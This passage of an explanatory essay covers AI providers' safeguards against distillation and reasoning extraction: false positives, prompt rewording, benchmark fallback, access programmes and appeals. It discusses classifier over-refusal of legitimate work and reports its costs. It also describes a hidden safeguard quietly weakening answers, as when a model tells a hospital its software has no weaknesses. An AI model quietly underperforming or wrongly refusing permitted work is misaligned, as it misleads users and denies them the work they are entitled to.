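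Visible restrictions are mostly better for honest users than hidden ones. A user who knows they were flagged can rephrase the request, complain, or take the work to another model. One commenter on the essay was checking the maths in a published machine learning paper when the new safeguard switched him to Opus 4.8. The answers were good enough that he wouldn't have noticed the switch without the message. His work shouldn't have triggered the safeguard, and because of the message he could report the mistake.

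Those reports also improve the classifier. The essay argues that user complaints have made Anthropic's filters more accurate over the years, and that a hidden filter cuts off this source of corrections. The company could also widen a hidden filter without outsiders knowing for sure. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it asked users to report mistaken flags and gave API customers an appeal form.

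Because people can probe a visible filter, Anthropic said it would have to accept more false positives, which affect honest users, while it improved the classifiers. thezvi still prefers a visible filter, because a hidden one also affects people whose requests it leaves alone. In his example, the hidden version acts on 0.03% of requests but makes users nervous about 3%. Out of a million requests, it would weaken 300 answers, and users would doubt 30,000, at least 29,700 of which had not been weakened. If a visible version acted ten times as often, 3,000 requests would go to Opus 4.8, and everybody else would know that they were getting full-strength answers from Fable.

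The 3% figure is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Even if users doubted only 0.5% of answers, there would be 5,000 doubted answers, more than the number of visible fallbacks. A visible filter would look worse only if it fired far more often or if its fallback model were poor.

thezvi also makes a point in Anthropic's defence. Every AI company already shapes its models in ways that users can't see, for example by training them to avoid sexual or violent content. But that sort of training usually affects all customers alike, so outsiders can study it. The hidden safeguard would have treated similar customers differently according to a guess about their purpose, which is much harder to detect from outside.

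The essay raises but does not answer the question of why Anthropic doesn't use hidden safeguards against cyberattacks, which seem more urgent, if these safeguards resist probing so well. They might work badly there because an attacker soon finds out whether an exploit works, while a poor decision about a training run may take weeks to show. They could also endanger defenders. A hospital that asked Fable to look for weaknesses in its software might be told there were none, when the safeguard had stopped the model from looking properly.

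thezvi suggests other ways to keep rivals out without deceiving anybody: banning accounts, blocking suspected users from Fable or admitting only approved users. Approval would suit an established safety laboratory that can prove its identity better than an unknown researcher, and Anthropic would again have to work out who its customers are.

### Where the rule stands now

The visible version is still in force and now covers Opus 5.5 as well as Fable. Anthropic admitted in June that it had put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch Fable sooner. It now cites a low false positive rate as a reason to charge for these refusals, which suggests that the classifier has become more accurate. Research on training methods remains hard to classify, because the same experiment can contribute to a university paper or a rival's next model.

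OpenAI and Google don't appear to have announced an equivalent. OpenAI's new usage policies tighten the rules for customers who are building a substitute for its models, but its public guidance on blocked requests doesn't describe a check for help with training code. Google has its contract clause. Both companies could be limiting such help without saying so, which would be hard for outsiders to detect.

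## What legitimate developers run into and what they can do

Machine learning engineers at least know that Anthropic has a rule about their kind of work, but most other developers who trigger a check for model copying have no reason to expect it, because they are following what used to be standard practice.

### Agents that write down their thoughts

A lot of agent software has the model write a thought before each action. For example, a tool that looks up insurance policies might take a policy number and a "thought" explaining why the model is looking up that policy. Anthropic lists reasoning fields in tool inputs among the common causes of extraction refusals, along with scratchpads that the model fills in before it answers, private notes, and running logs of its reasoning.

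The words that trigger a refusal can be hard to find because they may be in the system prompt, a tool's description or a skill, which is a package of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of job. A developer who installs someone else's skill could start getting refusals without changing any code.

The longer the task, the more likely it is to meet a false flag. On the earlier assumption of an independent 0.1% chance per request, the chance that an agent making 200 calls meets at least one wrongful stop is

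1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

If ten such agents work on one job, the chance rises to about 86%. To keep the risk for a single 200-call run below 1%, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.005%, or one call in 20,000.

A stop can also waste the work done before it. An agent that had to start again after every wrongful stop would need about 222 calls on average to finish a 200-call task. Refusals cluster around particular wordings, so an agent with carefully worded prompts would need fewer calls, but one with badly worded prompts might never finish.

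### Rewording a declined request

The insurance developer's instructions might originally have read:

> Decide whether the policy covers this claim. Return JSON with the fields "decision" and "reasoning". In "reasoning", write out your full thinking before you decide.

Anthropic suggests asking instead for a short explanation, the evidence behind the result or a summary of the actions the model took. A version that follows this advice would be:

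> Decide whether the policy covers this claim. Return JSON with the fields "decision", "explanation" and "evidence". In "explanation", give the main reason in one or two sentences. In "evidence", list the policy clauses and dates that support the decision.

The developer can also set the API's "display" option to "summarized" and read a summary of the model's thinking separately from the JSON. Claude Haiku 5.5 omits this summary by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

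The new fields are easier to check automatically than the old field's page of free-form thinking. If the tool rejected a claim because the model misread a date, the wrong date should appear under "evidence", where a program can compare it with the file. But the new fields probably won't show that the model's reasoning included an older policy at first and then mistakenly left it out, and the summary may not either.

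A developer who wanted the reasoning field to improve accuracy can probably drop it, because thinking is always on in Opus 5.5 and an effort setting controls how much the model does. If the classifier also declines the reworded request, the developer can contact Anthropic support with the request ID.

### Benchmarks answered by two models

Evaluators have less freedom to reword their prompts, because a model's score is hard to compare with others unless every model gets the same questions. Their traffic can also look much like that of someone copying a model, since they send thousands of similar questions, often ask the model to show its working, and repeat the process when a new model comes out.

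Any automatic fallback to another model can distort test results, though the best-documented cases came from the biology and cybersecurity classifiers. When Anthropic released Fable 5, several organisations found that Opus 4.8 was answering some of their questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that this happened on roughly 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis counted those answers, so its score reflects both models.

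Vals AI, which tests models on work-related tasks, scored Fable 5 both ways. It did the same for the next version in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026):

| Test | Model | Score with fallback answers counted | Score with fallback answers marked as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, an overall score | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
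| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |

On GPQA Diamond, the stricter count moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Neither score measures how much science Fable knows, because the first includes right answers that Opus supplied to about 38% of the questions, and the second counts against Fable the questions it never got to answer. On Terminal-Bench, other models helped with 23 of 267 tasks, and based on the two scores, 16 of those attempts succeeded.

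The effect of the switch is clearer on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. According to The Batch, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, but only 17.6% of those where its safeguards switched to Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about the same on the tasks Fable handled alone (23.8%) as on the whole test (24.0%), so the tasks that triggered the switch don't seem to have been harder. The switch was also easy to miss, because Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded it in a separate log entry and not in the answer.

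Scores can also change with the surrounding software and the date. LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 on a biology benchmark through two harnesses, the programs that pass tasks to a model and carry out its actions. The model refused 49.3% of the time in one harness and 16.8% in the other. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after its release and later brought it back with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks, then measured 54.8% on its software test, about 10 points below the June score. An evaluator who reports a score without the date, harness and fallback setting therefore omits details that can matter more than the choice of model.

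ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, keeps some test questions private and requires every provider it tests to agree not to retain them. Fable 5 users had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, so ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model. It offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. In July, it published verified scores for another Anthropic model in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), so it evidently had no general objection to testing Claude.

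Both sides had good reasons. Keeping exchanges helps a provider find patterns across accounts, but a private test loses its value if the questions leak. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version, Anthropic promised a system that stores exchanges in the customer's own cloud, and allowed eligible customers to use the model without retention until that system was available. Fable 5.2, released in November, still requires 30 days' retention by default, but Anthropic can authorise exceptions.

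### Makers of training data and small models

Developers who make synthetic training data use an API almost exactly as someone copying the model would. Their programs send thousands of planned prompts, save the best answers and perhaps ask the model to grade them. They might be training a small model to sort insurance claims, which the contract may well allow, but the provider can't tell that from the requests.

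This group may also get the least warning. None of Anthropic's refusal categories covers collecting harmless answers in bulk, so a developer could run a large job without any refusals and then lose the account.

In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Working hard to undersanding working of api, openai blocks your access*, one developer reported that OpenAI had disabled their API account and given the reason as "Distillation". The developer said they were building an automation platform and had written an experimental agent that chose among fictional tools and answered in JSON. They guessed that the repetitive JSON calls looked like an attempt to copy the model. When they last posted, they had contacted support but not heard back.

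This is only the developer's version of events, and nobody in the thread knew why OpenAI had acted. But the developer's guess is plausible, because thousands of recorded choices among made-up tools would be good material for teaching another model to use tools, whatever the developer intended. Cases where a provider only slows an account are less likely to become public, because the customer may never learn the reason.

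Closures of this kind have probably been rare. Lambert writes in Interconnects that there had been only one prominent case of a provider restricting corporate accounts before the recent action against Chinese companies. He also thinks that most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some degree. If so, small developers have relied more on the providers' tolerance than on contract terms. OpenAI's and Anthropic's new defences make it riskier to assume this tolerance will last.

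Regulators and independent researchers may also be able to tell where synthetic text came from. Anthropic says it adds an invisible watermark to text from models released after 2 August 2026, as a European code of practice requires, and it extended this to three older models in November. The watermark doesn't identify the customer, but those with access to Anthropic's detection tool could find that a supposedly original dataset probably came from Claude.

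### Machine learning engineers

An engineer who asks for help with a data pipeline or a training job spread over many machines may trigger the "frontier_llm" check, since Anthropic lists both as examples of restricted work. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can also trigger it. Rewording the request doesn't always help, because its subject triggers the check.

The check evidently lets a good deal of work through. Vals AI tested Fable 5.1 on five tasks in which a model does language-model research by itself. Fable came first with 35.03%, ahead of Opus 5 at 32.10%. Fable probably wouldn't have led if its safeguards had stopped most of the work, although Vals AI didn't say in its announcement whether another model helped with any of the tasks.

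The same result gives a rough idea of what an engineer loses when Opus 5 takes over a request. The gap on this test is about 3 points, so an occasional switch may not matter much. But an engineer whose whole project falls in the restricted category loses that much on every request. A switch in the middle of an experiment can also be worse than using either model alone, because the code written before and after it may rest on different assumptions.

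### Researchers who study model reasoning

Researchers who want to know whether a model's written reasoning leads to its answer can cut or change part of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. With closed models, they have only an encrypted block that they can't edit, and the extraction classifier blocks requests for the model to print its reasoning.

These researchers could try keeping the reasoning block and changing the conversation around it, but Anthropic's newest models reject that too. Anthropic concedes that changing earlier context has legitimate uses. Its main workaround is to drop the affected blocks, which lets an ordinary application continue but removes what the researchers want to study.

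*Structured Access for Third Party Research* reports on interviews with AI researchers about the access they need. Insufficient access often limited their work, but the kind they needed varied greatly between research areas. The paper recommends special research APIs, which seem a better fit than loosening a single classifier because studying token probabilities and retraining a model require quite different kinds of access.

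### Vetted access for some professions

Security professionals can get looser safeguards by proving who they are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Individuals can apply for the lowest, which covers work such as analysing malware, with a government photo ID and a description of what they do. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, need stronger evidence, such as an accreditation or a recognised certificate, and their reviews take two weeks or more.

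Anthropic warns that approved users may still get refusals for permitted work. By default, the programme covers only internal use, so a company that sells security services needs separate approval for each service. It can't yet get approval for a product that lets customers prompt the model. From 15 December, even the lowest tier bans long-lived API keys, which may mean a fair amount of extra work for a one-person business.

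Access for biologists is at an earlier stage. Anthropic has kept professional biology work on its Opus models while it sets up an access programme with the American government, and it has enrolled the first participants. OpenAI asks applicants to its biology programme to show their identity, their affiliation and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission.

No comparable programme appears to exist for machine learning research. Anthropic named only the cybersecurity and life sciences programmes when it released Fable 5.1, and it said that all other safeguards would still apply to life scientists. A biologist who also trains language models could therefore get permission for biology work and still have requests for training code declined.

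Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes a grant of free API credits, normally worth $1,000, for people who work on AI safety. The grant doesn't include access to unreleased models or an exemption from the usage policy. Researchers can get an exemption only if they already work closely with an Anthropic employee, who can ask for an internal review. Anthropic suggests its bug bounty programme for people who study jailbreaks. These arrangements help researchers with connections at the company much more than doctoral students without them.

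A programme for machine learning would also be harder to run than one for security. A certified penetration tester is probably someone Anthropic wants to help, but a skilled language-model engineer could just as easily be building a rival. Anthropic would have to judge the project instead, perhaps by asking which model the applicant was training, how large it was and who could use it. A small university model that its makers never release should be an easy case.

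### Designing for fallback

Developers can limit the damage from refusals by setting up fallback. The setting applies to a single request, so the software has to include it in every call to the model. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that retry buttons and similar features often build their own requests and leave it out. They wrote the guide for Fable 5's launch, when they called the safeguards "deliberately conservative" and expected harmless technical work to trigger them.

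When an agent starts other agents, its fallback setting doesn't carry over to them. If one agent switches to another model, the rest stay on their current model, so the final output may combine work from two models of different ability.

The software should record which model answered each request, not only which model the developer asked for. In a streamed response, the opening message can name the original model even if another takes over later. Anthropic recommends checking the usage record at the end, which lists each attempt. It also recommends an alert for when the gap between refusals and successful fallbacks grows, since that gap is the number of requests that no model answered.

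These logs matter most when a team compares two versions of a product. Suppose 2% of version A's requests go to a weaker model, compared with 15% of version B's, because B's instructions contain a word that triggers the classifier. B may look worse simply because the weaker model handles more of its requests, and without the logs the team could discard the better design.

None of this helps with a request declined as reasoning extraction, which has no recommended fallback. It makes more sense to search every prompt, skill and tool description before release for wording that could trigger the refusal, and to test the whole agent on a few ordinary tasks.

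### Getting a decision reviewed

A customer who thinks OpenAI closed their account by mistake can appeal through the link in the closure email or by filling in a form. OpenAI asks for the user and organisation IDs and an explanation of the activity. A developer accused of distillation would probably benefit from explaining what the saved outputs were for, which model they trained and whether anyone outside the company uses it. OpenAI doesn't promise to restore the account, and its guidance sets no deadline for a decision.

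A company that depends on one API could go out of business while it waits. It can reduce that risk by keeping copies of its prompts and test results outside the provider's systems and testing a second provider's model in advance. These precautions cost money every month and most companies will never need them, so they're probably worthwhile only for a product that customers can't do without.

When a platform passes on requests from many customers, one customer who copies a model can endanger everyone else's access. Since 20 October, these platforms have been able to tell Anthropic which end customer each request is for. Anthropic can then restrict that customer without cutting off the platform, and the platform can check which customers Anthropic has restricted. This helps only if the platform knows its own customers and Anthropic restricts the right one.

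### Training on outputs with permission

A developer who needs another model's outputs for training can use a provider's own service. According to one reply in the forum thread, OpenAI documented a way to have GPT-4o write examples and to train a smaller GPT-4o model on them. Customers can use the resulting model only through OpenAI, so this permitted form of distillation doesn't suit a hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers. Another reply says that OpenAI later withdrew the documented process.

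In March 2026, Anthropic had no fine-tuning API of its own, and customers could fine-tune Claude only through a preview on Amazon's cloud service.

Developers could ask the provider for written permission when the contract neither clearly allows nor clearly forbids their project. A useful request would name the model the developer wants to train, the kind and amount of output it would use, and who will use the result. A large customer with a contact at the provider is much more likely to get an answer than a start-up that writes to a general support address. Even with permission, the automatic checks might still apply unless the provider marks the account, as Anthropic does for the collaborators it exempts.

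Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. The developer can save the full reasoning traces, edit them, read the token probabilities and train on everything, as long as the licence allows it. No provider can close the account. But the developer gives up some capability and has to pay for computing power or find a company to host the model. Many of the best of these models are Chinese, so building a product on them also brings the regulatory risk that worries Lambert.

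For a narrow task, the loss of capability may not matter. A model that sorts insurance claims doesn't need to learn from the strongest coding agent. It makes sense to try an open teacher first and ask for permission to use a closed one only if the results fall short.

### Who pays for mistakes

The customer bears nearly all the cost of a wrongful refusal, and the charge for the refusal itself is usually the smallest part. If an agent makes 200 calls, each with a 0.1% chance of a billed refusal, the refusals add about 0.1% to its bill, assuming the declined calls are of average length. Restarting the task from the beginning after each refusal adds about 11% to the number of calls, and somebody also has to find the cause.

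Anthropic's fallback credit covers one small part of this, the cost of storing the conversation again for the second model. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* explains that customers on Amazon's service must use the credit within five minutes and resend exactly the same instructions, messages and tools, so developers lose it if they revise the prompt before resending.

A provider has its own reasons to avoid refusing legitimate requests, because annoyed customers can leave. But it loses little from any single false positive and could lose a great deal from a successful copying campaign, so it will tend to accept more false positives than its customers would choose. Refunding customers for mistaken refusals would reduce this tendency a little and give the provider a reason to find its mistakes.

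Customers can't easily judge how often the safeguards flag harmless requests, because Anthropic reports improvements without giving the starting rates. It says that Fable's latest biology safeguards flag 85% fewer harmless elementary questions than those it launched with, and that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. An 85% drop could mean that the biology safeguards went from flagging 10% of such questions to 1.5%, or from 1% to 0.15%.

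Anthropic says only that it measures low volumes of false positives for "frontier_llm" refusals. A low volume overall can still mean a high rate for developers who train language models. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1,000 of every 10 million requests, or 0.01%. If only 20,000 of those requests are about training language models and they include all the wrongly flagged ones, the false positive rate for that work is 5%. A rate for each type of work would be far more useful to these developers than a total.

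Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many accounts it has closed for suspected distillation, how many of those customers appealed, or how many got their accounts back. Without these numbers, a small company can't estimate how likely it is to lose its account by mistake, or how long it would have to manage without one.
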